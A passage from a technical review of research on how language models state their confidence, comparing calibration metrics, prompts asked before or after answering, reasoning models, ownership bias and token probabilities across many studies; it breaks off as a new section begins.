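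SteerConf also uses the combined confidence to choose the final answer, which lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy from 64.9% to 61.4%. Taking the most common answer instead raised accuracy to 66.8%, with nearly the same ECE. A user who tries the method would therefore do better to use its confidence formula with the most common answer.

### Replies without a usable number

All these scores leave out replies in which a script can't find a number. Dai and Wang dropped every reply that broke their format. In a pilot run without the instruction to give a whole number, about 8% of replies contained decimals or ranges such as "85–90". A reply can also contain a clear number that means nothing on the scale, like the out-of-range numbers on the scale of 3 to 38.

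Karmakar and Chatterjee worded each task in several ways, always followed by the same request for confidence, and recorded how often their script found a number in the reply. With one wording, the script found a number in 0.2% of Mistral 7B's replies about film reviews, 0.6% of those about news topics and 4.6% of those about whether one sentence follows from another, out of 500 replies for each task. With three other wordings, the rate ranged from 29% to 100%, and in most cases it was above 80%. An average over all the wordings would have been between 60% and 70%, which would have suggested a moderate problem and hidden the almost complete failure of one wording.

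The script may have caused some of the failures because it allowed only eight tokens for the reply. A model that began with "I am confident in my answer because" would run out of room before reaching a number. When the request was for a percentage, failures still occurred, but some were in different places.

Dropping the failed replies biases the results if those replies differ from the rest. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. It states 90% confidence in 70 answers, 56 of them right, and is vague about its confidence in the other 30, 4 of them right. On the 70 usable replies, its accuracy is 80% and its ECE is 0.10. If it had stated 90% for the other 30 as well, its ECE would have been 0.30. A vague reply may have been the more honest response to those 30 questions. If so, the score should reflect that, which it can't do if it is based only on the other 70.

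The bias can run the other way if a model gives vague replies mainly to easy questions. Researchers can check the direction without collecting more replies, because they know which answers are right even when the model states no confidence. If the dropped answers are about as accurate as the rest, leaving them out probably does little harm. Karmakar and Chatterjee leave out any combination of model, task and wording in which fewer than 80% of the replies contain a number. They recommend publishing the percentage of replies with a number for each combination and testing at least two ways of asking.

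## Asking before, with or after the answer

Someone deciding whether to hand a problem to a model wants its confidence before it starts. Someone who already has an answer wants to know whether to trust it. These are different probabilities, and Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, write them as

$$p_{\text{before}} = P(c = 1 \mid x) \qquad\qquad p_{\text{after}} = P(c = 1 \mid x, z, \hat{y})$$

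Here x is the question, z is the model's written reasoning, ŷ is its answer, and c is 1 if the answer is right. The first is the chance that the model will answer the question correctly, and the second is the chance that this particular answer is right.

Suppose a model solves a certain problem in six attempts out of ten. Before it starts, the best confidence it can state is 60% for every attempt. Afterwards, it has a solution to check. Five of the ten solutions pass the check, and all five are right. Of the five that fail, one is right. The best confidence is now 100% for a solution that passes and 20% for one that fails, which lowers the Brier score from 0.24 to 0.08.

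The average confidence is still 60%, as it should be, because p_before is the average of p_after over all the answers the model might give. If a model's confidence rises on average while it answers, the model was miscalibrated before or after answering. The later number can improve on the earlier one only by being higher for good attempts than for bad ones.

Finlay and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to state its confidence before and after answering. On three sets of questions unlike its training data, its confidence was on average 5.0 points higher after answering than before when the answer was right and 3.6 points lower when it was wrong, so answering improved the model's estimate of its chances only slightly.

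### The same questions, before and after

In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) asked seven models for their confidence before and after they answered questions from nine collections. In the first prompt, Kale told the model to think briefly about the problem's difficulty and the likely mistakes without solving it, and to reply only with a percentage. Kale then gave the model the problem again to solve, and in a third prompt asked how likely its answer was to be correct.

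| Model and subject | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, facts | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4, logic | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, maths | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, facts | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, maths | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
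| Five open-weight models, facts | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Five open-weight models, logic | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Five open-weight models, maths | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

The later number was usually slightly better, with AUROC rising in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and subject, typically by about 0.04. Kale reports the largest improvements in maths, where a worked solution gives the model the most to check, but that result depends on Claude. Claude's early confidence did not predict which maths problems it would get wrong, but its later confidence predicted them fairly well. For the other six models, AUROC rose by an average of 0.03 in maths and 0.05 on factual questions.

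The ECE figures are probably worse than they would be in ordinary use. Kale chose the questions so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65% of the total, so a model that is good at school maths was tested on an unusually large share of questions it gets wrong. This doesn't affect AUROC, which doesn't depend on the proportion of right and wrong answers. Asking for confidence after the answer takes about 2.3 to 2.5 times as much computing as asking before, by Kale's estimate, because the model has to answer first.

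Results from programming point weakly in the other direction. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 a hundred tasks that required changes to existing software. A separate run of the same model estimated the chance of success, either beforehand from the task and the existing code, or after reviewing the finished change. The early estimates separated successes from failures slightly better for all three models, with AUROCs of 0.62, 0.53 and 0.64, against 0.58, 0.51 and 0.55 for the reviews. With only a hundred tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant. Both kinds of estimate were far too high. After reviewing its changes, GPT-5.2-Codex put the chance of success at 73% on average, but 35% of them worked.

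Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code reassures the reviewer. On one task, the early estimate of success was 45% because the solution depended on a name the model couldn't look up. The reviewing run's estimate rose to 82% because the code looked sensible, but the code failed. When the researchers told reviewers to look for bugs before giving a number, Claude's AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64, level with that of its early estimates. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the same instruction lowered the estimates about equally for code that worked and code that didn't. This brought the estimates closer to the actual success rate overall but didn't make them better at separating working code from failing code.

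The reviewers saw the finished code but not the steps that led to it, so their task differed from rating an answer in the same conversation. In another test, a run of the same model read the work in progress, but seeing the steps was not enough to help. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, and it fell slightly more on the tasks that succeeded than on those that failed.

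### Asking without an answer

In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) used separate prompts to ask for confidence and answers. Their method, Answer-Free Confidence Estimation, uses one prompt to show a model ten questions and ask how many it can answer correctly, and another to collect the answers. They compared it with several other prompts. The most similar is a quiz prompt that asks for the ten answers and the estimated score in one reply.

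They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B on multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology, from high-school to doctoral level. The table compares ECE with the quiz prompt and with the answer-free prompt. The doctoral-level figures average the three subjects.

| Model | Doctoral level, with answers | Doctoral level, answer-free | College biology, with answers | College biology, answer-free |
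|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.281 | 0.157 | 0.050 | 0.036 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.502 | 0.161 | 0.079 | 0.171 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.386 | 0.168 | 0.050 | 0.171 |

The method helped most where the models were most overconfident. On doctoral-level questions, it cut ECE by between 44% and 68%. On college biology, where all three models were right about nine times in ten, Claude and Llama underestimated their scores and their ECE rose. Xu and colleagues report that the method reduced GPT-4o's ECE by 58% across all nine tests compared with asking about each question separately, but their results by subject show that the reduction was 58% for Claude and 43% for GPT-4o.

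On 100 hard factual questions, GPT-4o estimated that it would get 78% right when it answered in the same reply and 25% when it didn't. It got 36% right in both cases, so the answer-free estimate was 11 points too low and the other 42 points too high. (The published ECE of 0.06 for the answer-free prompt can't be right, because ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy.)

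This seems to contradict Kale's finding that confidence improves after the answer. But in the multiple-choice tests, the answers were single letters with no working, so writing them gave the model almost nothing new to check. Xu and colleagues also measured only calibration. A count out of ten doesn't show which answers are doubtful, so it is little help to someone deciding what to check. They did not try asking for the count in a new message after the answers. The benefit may come from separating the two requests, in which case asking afterwards might work just as well.

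### Assigned personas

Xu and colleagues then used the answer-free method to test personas, which are roles that a prompt assigns to a model. The models were about equally accurate whether they answered as an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person, but their confidence estimates varied much more. Compared with the models' estimates for themselves, the estimates were too high for the expert and too low for the layman.

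The prompt's wording makes this less surprising. It described a person, "A", as an expert or a layman in the subject and asked how many questions A could answer. A real layman would get fewer right, so a low estimate for the layman was reasonable.

The prompts about race, gender and age are a better test, because they told the model "You are a" member of the group and asked how many questions "you" could answer. Accuracy again hardly changed. Llama and Claude underestimated their scores in every group. They did so more when told they were women than men, and more when given an age of 18 to 24 or 55 and over than an age in between. GPT-4o's estimates varied little. The results for race are unclear, because the paper's introduction describes Asian personas as more confident than others, while its conclusion lists them among the underconfident ones. These results suggest that giving a model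 a role, as companies often do in their products, can change its stated confidence with little effect on its accuracy.

### Reasoning before the number

If models judge their confidence better after answering because they have work to check, more reasoning should help. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six reasoning models with instruction-tuned versions of the same four underlying models. All of them had to reason step by step, first about the question and then about their confidence. But the reasoning models often considered other answers and changed course, while the instruction-tuned models mostly argued straight to a conclusion.

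The reasoning models did better on all three of ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of 36 comparisons. (The published results for two of them, QwQ and Qwen3, are identical to the last digit, which suggests a copying error. Leaving one out makes the count 27 of 30.) The gain in AUROC was sometimes tiny. On trivia, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model from DeepSeek, had an AUROC of 0.782 against 0.769 for the ordinary Qwen2.5-32B, although its ECE was much lower, at 0.042 against 0.129. The two were about equally accurate, so the lower ECE did not come from better answers.

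Yoon and colleagues tested which part of the reasoning mattered by removing pieces of it and having R1-Distill-Qwen-32B answer the trivia questions again from what was left.

| Reasoning left in place | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| All but the part about confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| All but hedging words such as "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| All but the alternatives and changes of course | 0.161 | 0.734 |
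| None | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Removing the alternatives raised ECE to about the level seen with no reasoning at all. The remaining reasoning supported only the chosen answer, so high confidence would be expected. Reasoning about confidence itself made little difference. Without the hedging words, the model stated almost only two confidence levels, 95% and 65%. It was more overconfident, but its answers at 65% were mostly wrong, so its confidence was better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones.

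Non-reasoning models can get some of the same benefit from a prompt. When Yoon and colleagues added three examples of a reasoning model's thinking to GLM-4-32B's prompt, its ECE on trivia fell from 0.150 to 0.029 and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796.

Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested some of the same models in *Thinking Out Loud* and found that reasoning could make calibration worse on hard factual questions. On competition maths, the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had an ECE of 0.240, against 0.752 for Qwen2.5-32B. Most of this difference came from accuracy, which was 66% against 10%. The scores suggest that average confidence was similar, near 90% and 85%. The reasoning model also had a higher AUROC, at 0.813 against 0.695. On the factual questions of SimpleQA, however, its ECE was higher, at 0.702 against 0.623, and the AUROCs were almost equal.

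The reasoning model also declined far fewer questions. Across two factual tests, Qwen2.5-32B said it didn't know or otherwise gave no answer 2,492 times, and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B did so 76 times. The scores cover only attempted questions, so the reasoning model's scores include many questions that the ordinary model skipped. That explains part of the gap, but the reasoning model's ECE was still higher on the questions both models attempted (0.640 against 0.591). The full DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, was better calibrated on SimpleQA than the ordinary DeepSeek-V3, with an ECE of 0.324 against 0.515.

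The two studies disagree about the same pair of 32-billion-parameter models, probably largely because their questions differed in difficulty. Both models got over 70% of the trivia questions right but only 5% to 7% of SimpleQA. Yoon and colleagues found that reasoning models rarely state a confidence below 55%, which does little harm on the trivia questions but makes them severely overconfident on SimpleQA.

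Zeng and colleagues also compared asking for confidence with the answer and asking for it in a second turn. The second turn gave a lower ECE in 15 of 18 comparisons for the ordinary models, but in only 11 of 30 for the reasoning models. A reasoning model has often checked its answer before it states the first number, so a second request may add less. On SimpleQA, the second turn raised DeepSeek-R1's ECE from 0.324 to 0.551.

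Results from 2026 are also mixed. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) reports that giving models more room to reason makes them overconfident. It set the amount of reasoning through the prompt, for example by asking for a chain of thought of two or three sentences. A passage that short is closer to a justification than to the long, self-correcting reasoning that Yoon and colleagues studied.

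*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images. Reasoning improved calibration in all 16 comparisons when confidence was measured by agreement among repeated answers, but its effect on the calibration of stated confidence varied. For Gemma 3 4B, the ECE of stated confidence fell from 0.585 to 0.440 on maths problems but rose from 0.416 to 0.557 on questions that need general knowledge. Zeng and colleagues found the same split.

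Training a model to solve problems doesn't necessarily make its stated confidence more reliable either. When Finlay and colleagues rewarded two models only for correct answers to maths problems, both became more accurate, but the AUROC of their stated confidence fell from 0.64 to 0.50 for one model and from 0.61 to 0.53 for the other.

### What a second model can read in the reasoning

Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, controlled how long R1-Distill-Qwen-32B reasoned about 270 questions. If it stopped early, they added "Wait" to make it continue. With no reasoning, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56. Within the first 500 tokens of reasoning, AUROC reached 0.80 and accuracy rose from 41% to 63%. On factual questions, 200 tokens of reasoning raised AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84 but accuracy only from 51% to 53%, so most of that gain came from better confidence estimates rather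 than better answers.

Yoon and colleagues also added "Wait" and found no reliable gain. But they added it after the model had finished reasoning, while much of Podolak and Verma's improvement came from the first few hundred tokens.

Podolak and Verma then gave the reasoning to a second model, GPT-4o mini, without the final answer or the stated confidence. The reader first listed the candidate answers it found in the text. It then predicted which one the first model would give, and the researchers took the probability it assigned to each candidate. They measured its uncertainty as entropy:

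$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

If the reader gives Canberra 90% and Sydney 10%, its entropy H is 0.47. If it gives each 50%, H is 1. With the longest reasoning, the reader's entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.841, close to the 0.851 for the first model's stated confidence.

Podolak and Verma conclude that the model has no hidden measure of its uncertainty, and that the number it states mostly summarises the alternatives in its reasoning. The experiment supports a weaker but practically relevant claim, that a model's report on itself need not be better than the estimate of an outsider who can read its reasoning.

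The model's own number and the reader's score may not contain the same information. Their rank correlation was only 0.57, so they often disagreed about which answers were doubtful. Podolak and Verma don't report whether adding the model's number to the reader's score improved the prediction. An improvement would mean that the number contained something the reader had missed. Their prompt had also told the model to keep reassessing its confidence as it reasoned, so some of what the reader picked up was probably the model's own assessment, written out in words.

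A model that gives a poor confidence number without reasoning may still have the information to give a better one. Kale used the internal activity of open-weight models before they answered to predict whether they would be correct, and these predictions were better than the confidence the models stated at that point. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) examines whether models work out their confidence while they answer or only when a prompt asks for it.

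## Rating an answer that is held fixed

A new prompt usually changes both the model's answer and its confidence in that answer. For instance, when GPT-3.5 reasoned step by step about school maths, its calibration error fell mainly because it solved more problems. Experimenters isolate the prompt's effect on stated confidence by keeping the answer the same and changing only the text around it.

They can do this because a chat model receives the whole conversation as text each time the user sends a message. The text follows a fixed layout, called the chat template, that marks which parts the user wrote and which the model wrote. An experimenter can therefore put an answer the model never gave in the model's part, or move the same answer to the user's part. With an open-weight model, the experimenter can also read the probability the model assigns to a given answer after any text.

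Fixing the answer also separates two explanations of overconfidence. Kadavath and colleagues suspected in 2022 that models might be overconfident about their own answers, but pointed out that these answers may be harder to judge, because a model's own mistakes are the wrong answers it finds most plausible. Samples from small models were easier to sort into right and wrong, whatever the size of the model sorting them. Comparing a model's ratings of its own answers with its ratings of answers from other sources therefore doesn't separate the effect of the source from the effect of how hard the answers are to judge.

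### The model's answer or the user's

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six instruction-tuned open-weight models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, on the four-option exam questions of MMLU. They placed each option in the model's part of the conversation, as if the model had chosen it, and separately in the user's message, so both conditions used identical answers. They then measured confidence with P(True), a percentage, or one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high".

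Average confidence was higher for the model's "own" answers by 0.158 with P(True), 0.181 with percentages and 0.268 with phrases. The effect varied a lot between models. With percentages, it was 0.015 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 0.354 for the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3. GPT-5.2 was also more confident in its "own" answers, by 0.076, 0.112 and 0.222.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this "ownership bias", but part of it may come from the wording. In the percentage and phrase prompts, one version began with an instruction to answer the question and asked how confident the model was that "your answer" was correct. The other introduced a question "with answer" and asked about "the answer". The two versions therefore differed in wording as well as in the position of the answer.

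At least three of the four "own" answers were also ones the model would not have chosen. If a model gets 75% of such questions right, the fact that it chose option B is some evidence for B, so higher confidence in B is not obviously a mistake. Here the evidence was false, because the experimenters had chosen B. Their tests with open questions avoid this problem, since the model rated a single answer that it had generated. Depending on the method, confidence in "own" answers was still higher by 0.075 to 0.196 on an open version of MMLU, 0.101 to 0.195 on school maths and 0.080 to 0.109 on questions about common misconceptions.

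The paper contrasts the result with sycophancy, since a model that deferred to users should state more confidence in their answers. This contrast goes a little too far, because the user in this experiment presents a quiz question with an answer but never claims to believe the answer, so the model has no user opinion to defer to.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues tested the effect of ownership more directly in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025). Gemma 3 12B chose between two possible latitudes for a city, and a second message then gave it a chance to revise its choice. That message sometimes included advice, supposedly from another language model. The model could see its first answer in half of the conditions, and in the other half the letters "xx" replaced it. The researchers measured confidence as the token probability of the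 option the model first chose, not as a number the model stated.

A visible first answer raised that probability by 0.21 on average, although it gave the model no new information about the city. Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see it and 32.5% of the time when it could not. The difference disappeared when the researchers told Gemma that the answer came from another language model of similar size. Gemma then changed visible answers 33.2% of the time and hidden ones 31.3% of the time.

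Simple copying does not explain why the model tends to keep the displayed answer. In a very easy task, finding the even number in a pair, the researchers sometimes replaced the model's answer with the wrong one. The model then switched away from the displayed answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when the display was accurate. The attribution seems to matter most when the model is unsure.

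### Presenting the answer as the user's

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest fixing this by copying the model's answer into a user message and asking for the confidence there. This requires no training, and a chat user can do it by pasting the question and answer into a new conversation. The self-probing prompt that Xiong and colleagues tested in 2023 also shows the answer in a new chat. The table gives the averages for the six models on MMLU.

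| | P(True) | Percentage | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, answer shown as the model's | 0.288 | 0.608 | 0.501 |
| ECE, answer shown as the user's | 0.190 | 0.429 | 0.240 |
| Fall in ECE | 0.098 | 0.179 | 0.261 |
| Fall in average confidence | 0.158 | 0.181 | 0.268 |
| Brier score, answer shown as the user's | 0.208 | 0.352 | 0.181 |

The fix lowers ECE with all three methods, but in this experiment almost anything that lowered confidence would have done so. The models rated all four options of every question, so exactly a quarter of the rated answers were right, and average confidence was far higher than 25%. The confidences for the four options should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, they added up to between 198% and 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's. Wang and Stengel-Eskin use this kind of excess to correct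 a model's confidence.

Suppose a model gives every option 80% when it appears as the model's own answer and 60% when it appears as the user's. Its ECE falls from 0.55 to 0.35, but its AUROC is 0.5 in both cases because right and wrong options get the same confidence. The results for percentages and phrases look similar to this example, because ECE fell by almost exactly as much as average confidence. A model that wrote 25% beside every option would have an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.1875. Even after the fix, the percentages scored much worse than that, and the phrases only slightly better.

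Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues don't report AUROC, which would have shown directly whether discrimination improved. Their Brier scores answer part of the question, because the Brier score splits into two terms:

$$\text{Brier} = (\bar{p} - \bar{y})^2 + \text{Var}(p_i - y_i)$$

Here p̄ is the average confidence and ȳ is the share of rated answers that are right. Lowering every confidence by the same amount changes only the first term. ECE is never smaller than the gap between p̄ and ȳ, so the second term is at least the Brier score minus the square of ECE.

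For Qwen3 30B with percentages, the fix reduced the Brier score from 0.637 to 0.283. The lowest possible value of the second term barely changed, from 0.180 to 0.175, so nearly all of the improvement probably came from lower numbers. With phrases, the same model's Brier score fell from 0.492 to 0.064. The second term was at least 0.170 before the fix and at most 0.064 after it, which a uniform drop alone can't explain, so the phrases must also have become better at separating right options from wrong ones. The same calculation shows that this separation also improved with phrases for Qwen3 4B and, by a smaller amount, for Llama 3.1 8B. For the other three models, the result is inconclusive.

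The gain for Qwen3 4B is surprisingly large. Its Brier score with phrases was 0.060 after the fix, but it answers only 73% of the questions correctly. If it had given 100% to its chosen option and 0% to the other three, its score would have been about 0.135. Rating the options one at a time may work much better for this model than choosing among them, or the method of reading the confidence may have helped. The researchers took the reply whose probability rose most compared with a prompt that contained no question, rather than the number or phrase the model would have written. A chat user can't do this, so the fix may work less well in an ordinary conversation.

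The fix is worth trying with a model known to be overconfident, especially when there are no marked answers to use in correcting its level of confidence. The evidence that it helps in choosing which answers to check is much weaker and comes mainly from phrases.

### The same answer after different prompts

Token probabilities have a similar problem, because the probability of an answer depends on the text before it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, measured how much this affects comparisons between token probability and stated confidence. They tested five instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four collections of questions. Each model gave a short answer and a probability in one reply to the one-stage prompt by Tian and colleagues. Kim and Kang then kept the answer, the stated probability and the mark for correctness fixed, and measured the answer's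 token probability after several different texts.

They adjusted each probability for the length of the answer by taking the n-th root, where n is the number of tokens. The table shows the averages for the 20 combinations. The AUROC of stated confidence was 0.702 in every row because the stated numbers did not change.

| Text before the answer | Average token probability | AUROC of token probability |
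|---|---|---|
| The question and "Answer:", both in the user's message | 0.149 | 0.568 |
| The question in the user's message, "Answer:" in the model's reply | 0.185 | 0.549 |
| The question with an instruction to give only a short guess | 0.562 | 0.722 |
| The original prompt, which asks for a guess and a probability | 0.732 | 0.757 |

Stated confidence ranks the answers better than token probability in the first two rows and worse in the last two. Between the first row and the last, the better measure switched in 13 of the 20 combinations. In 8 of those, the difference between the measures was statistically clear in both rows; in the other 5, chance could explain the switch. The AUROC of token probability rose in all 20. Four larger models, one with 72 billion parameters, showed shifts at least as big.

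Most of the rise comes from the instruction to give a short guess, probably because a chat model tends to answer a plain question in a full sentence, which leaves little probability for the bare word "Canberra". Asking for a confidence number had little effect on the ranking.

Results from multiple-choice questions support this explanation. When the models saw lettered options and both prompts asked for a letter, AUROC differed between the prompts by only 0.043 on average, and the better measure was always the same under both. Most of that difference came from Qwen3.5-9B.

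The last row also has the advantage of using the prompt that produced the answers. To measure this advantage, Kim and Kang collected a second set of answers with the short-guess instruction and scored both sets after the original prompt. Token probabilities were 0.187 higher on average for the answers that the original prompt had produced, but the difference almost disappeared when both sets were scored after the plain question. This advantage does not explain all of the improvement in ranking, because the original prompt also improved the ranking of the second set, which it had not produced. AUROC for that set was 0.573 after the plain question, 0.730 after the original prompt, and 0.775 after the short-guess instruction that had produced it.

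The effect on calibration depends on how many answers are right. Average token probability was 0.149 after the plain question and 0.732 after the original prompt. If a model gets 30% of its answers right, the first average is about 15 points too low and the second about 43 points too high. If it gets 75% right, the first is about 60 points too low and the second only about 2 points too low. In the experiment, token probability was better calibrated after the original prompt in 8 of the 10 combinations where more than half of the answers were right, and in none where fewer than half were right. These gains and losses cancelled out, so the average ECE of token probability was about 0.31 with both prompts.

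Marking rules also matter, for the same reason. Requiring an exact match with a reference answer lowered measured accuracy. After the plain question, this brought accuracy closer to the token probabilities and further from the stated numbers, which shifted the ECE comparison by 0.181 in favour of token probability. After the original prompt, both measures were already too high, and the comparison moved by only 0.005.

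### Why published comparisons disagree

Papers disagree about whether stated confidence or the model's probabilities are the better measure. Kim and Kang contrast Tian and colleagues, who favoured stated numbers, with a 2024 paper by Ni and colleagues, who found token probability better for less common questions. Kim and Kang reviewed twelve papers that compare the two kinds of measure, which use fifteen methods in total. Six methods clearly read the model's probabilities from a prompt that did not ask for confidence, and five from one that did. For the other four, the papers did not fully specify the text before the answer.

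These papers also use "probability" to mean different things. Tian and colleagues used agreement among ten answers, not token probability. Ni and colleagues measured the probability of the answer's tokens when the prompt also asked the model whether it was certain. In Kim and Kang's experiment, that kind of prompt favours token probability.

This shows that the choice of prompt can reverse a conclusion, but the papers also used different models, questions and scores, so the prompt may not have caused any particular disagreement. Settling one of these disputes would require rerunning both methods on the same answers. Until then, a claim that one measure is better applies only to the prompt used to get the probabilities.

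*Not One Belief* found a similar problem in conversations. After one more user message, ECE fell for Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence, rose for its token probability, and did not change for P(True). Stated confidence tended to fall as the conversation went on, even when accuracy stayed flat, while token probability often rose as the model repeated itself. A comparison of these measures after the first reply may therefore not hold after the second.

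Developers who can read token probabilities can use them to decide which of a model's answers to show. Kim and Kang recommend reading the probabilities from the prompt that produced the answer, where they ranked answers slightly better than stated confidence did. A cutoff chosen with one prompt should not be used with another, because the average probability of the same answers can be 0.15 or 0.73, depending on the prompt.

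### Different answers to the same question

Kim and Kang also did the reverse, keeping the question and the prompt fixed and changing the answer. They wrote an answer after "Guess:" in the model's reply and let the model supply only the probability. Inserting an answer had little effect by itself. When they put the model's own answer back in, its average confidence changed by at most 0.022 in any of the 20 combinations.

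| Comparison | Difference in stated confidence |
|---|---|
| Main reference answer minus another accepted spelling (trivia) | +0.114 |
| The same, only where the two spellings differ | +0.152 |
| Right answer minus another model's wrong answer | +0.056 |
| The model's own wrong answer minus another model's wrong answer | +0.044 |
| Right answer minus the model's own wrong answer | −0.008 |

The spelling of a correct answer affected the models' confidence twice as much as whether the answer was correct. The main reference spelling is probably more familiar to the models, since it matched their own correct answers in 77% of cases, compared with 18% for the other spelling. On trivia questions, the right answer in the less familiar spelling got slightly less confidence than a plausible wrong answer, by 0.019.

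The models gave the right answer higher confidence than the wrong one in 32% of pairs, equal confidence in 46% and lower confidence in 22%. Choosing the answer with the higher stated confidence, and guessing when the two were tied, would therefore be right 55% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Yet the same models had an average AUROC of 0.702 for their own answers. Both results can hold because AUROC mostly compares answers to different questions. A model can score well by stating high confidence on easy questions and low confidence on hard ones, even if it would state nearly the same confidence for a right and a wrong answer to the same question.

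Difficult questions are more likely to appear in this comparison because each pair needs a plausible wrong answer from another model. The models' own answers were right on only about 24% of these questions. A model that can't answer a question should give similar confidence to two plausible candidates, but that confidence should be low. Instead, the averages were 0.821 for reference answers and 0.761 for plausible wrong ones.

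The models also stated more confidence in their own wrong answers than in another model's wrong answers, even though the prompt didn't identify who had written them. The effect of ownership described above can't explain this, because all the supplied answers appeared in the model's part of the conversation. The models may state more confidence in answers to which they assign a higher probability. Copying an answer into a user message would not remove that tendency.

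Seo, Lim and Kim (2025), in *ADVICE*, go further and argue that stated confidence is nearly independent of the answer, and that this is a main cause of overconfidence. They took Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B and collected up to 30 different answers to each trivia question, or used the options of multiple-choice questions. For each answer, they recorded the probability that the model assigned to every possible confidence rating. They then compared these distributions for each pair of answers to the same question, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

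$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c P(c)\ln\frac{P(c)}{M(c)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c Q(c)\ln\frac{Q(c)}{M(c)}, \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

P and Q are the two distributions over the ratings c. The divergence is 0 if they are identical and about 0.69 if they have no rating in common. Most pairs had a divergence close to 0, and Seo and colleagues counted a divergence of up to 0.1 as similar.

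That threshold is generous, because a low divergence can hide differences that would matter to a user. Suppose a model rates answers from 0 to 9. For one answer, it gives the rating 9 a probability of 0.9 and the rating 5 a probability of 0.1, and for another, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is only 0.06, but the average rating falls from 8.6 to 7.4, or 13 percentage points of confidence. That is more than twice the difference that Kim and Kang found between right answers and plausible wrong ones.

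Similar distributions could also result from a model that states high confidence in everything. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence in more than 90% of replies to a minimal request. If a model nearly always writes 9, its ratings of any two answers will look alike, and we can't tell from the similarity why it writes 9.

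In a second test, which gives stronger evidence, Seo and colleagues replaced the answer with meaningless filler tokens of the same length, and the models still stated high confidence. With no answer to rate, that confidence must have come from the rest of the prompt or from a tendency to write high numbers. Filler tokens are unusual input, though, so a model's response to them may be a poor guide to how it rates ordinary answers.

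The models' confidence was also almost useless for finding errors. AUROC ranged from 0.50 to 0.56 across Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B on trivia, exam and logic questions. Telling the models explicitly to consider their answer raised AUROC by at most 0.035. The scales may explain some of this weakness, because they had only five letters or ten digits and so produced many ties. Kim and Kang's similarly sized models did much better with decimals.

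Models do respond to an obviously unsuitable answer, so "nearly independent" is too strong as a general description. In Kim and Kang's test, stated confidence fell to an average of 0.183 when the supplied answer belonged to a different question. Models respond much less to the difference between a right answer and a believable wrong one, which is the difference users need them to detect. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) also substituted answers and found that inflated confidence depends little on whether the answer is correct.

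It is harder to establish that neglect of the answer causes the inaccurate confidence. When Seo and colleagues trained Gemma to give right and wrong answers different ratings, its AUROC on trivia rose from 0.53 to 0.77, as their diagnosis predicts. But ConfTuner, an earlier training method that rewards accurate confidence without specifically targeting dependence on the answer, raised it to 0.83, so improvement after training is weak evidence for that cause.

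If the question matters more than the particular answer, another model might predict a model's mistakes as well as the model itself can. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B to predict their own and each other's correctness. When they saw only the question, the two were about equally good at predicting Qwen's correctness, and Llama's. When they also saw the answer, Qwen was better at judging both models, so general ability helped more than being the model that had answered.

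Averages of this kind may hide some self-knowledge, because different models often get the same questions right and wrong. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, therefore looked separately at questions that some models got right and others got wrong. They trained classifiers on each model's internal activity as it read a question. On factual questions, a model's own activity predicted its correctness better than another model's did, but on maths problems it had no consistent advantage. So at least for factual questions, a model contains some information about its chances of being right that another model lacks, whether or not its stated confidence reflects that information.

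## What the stated number reflects inside the model

A model that answers "Canberra" and then writes "90%" could have arrived at that number in several ways. Researchers have tested four accounts:

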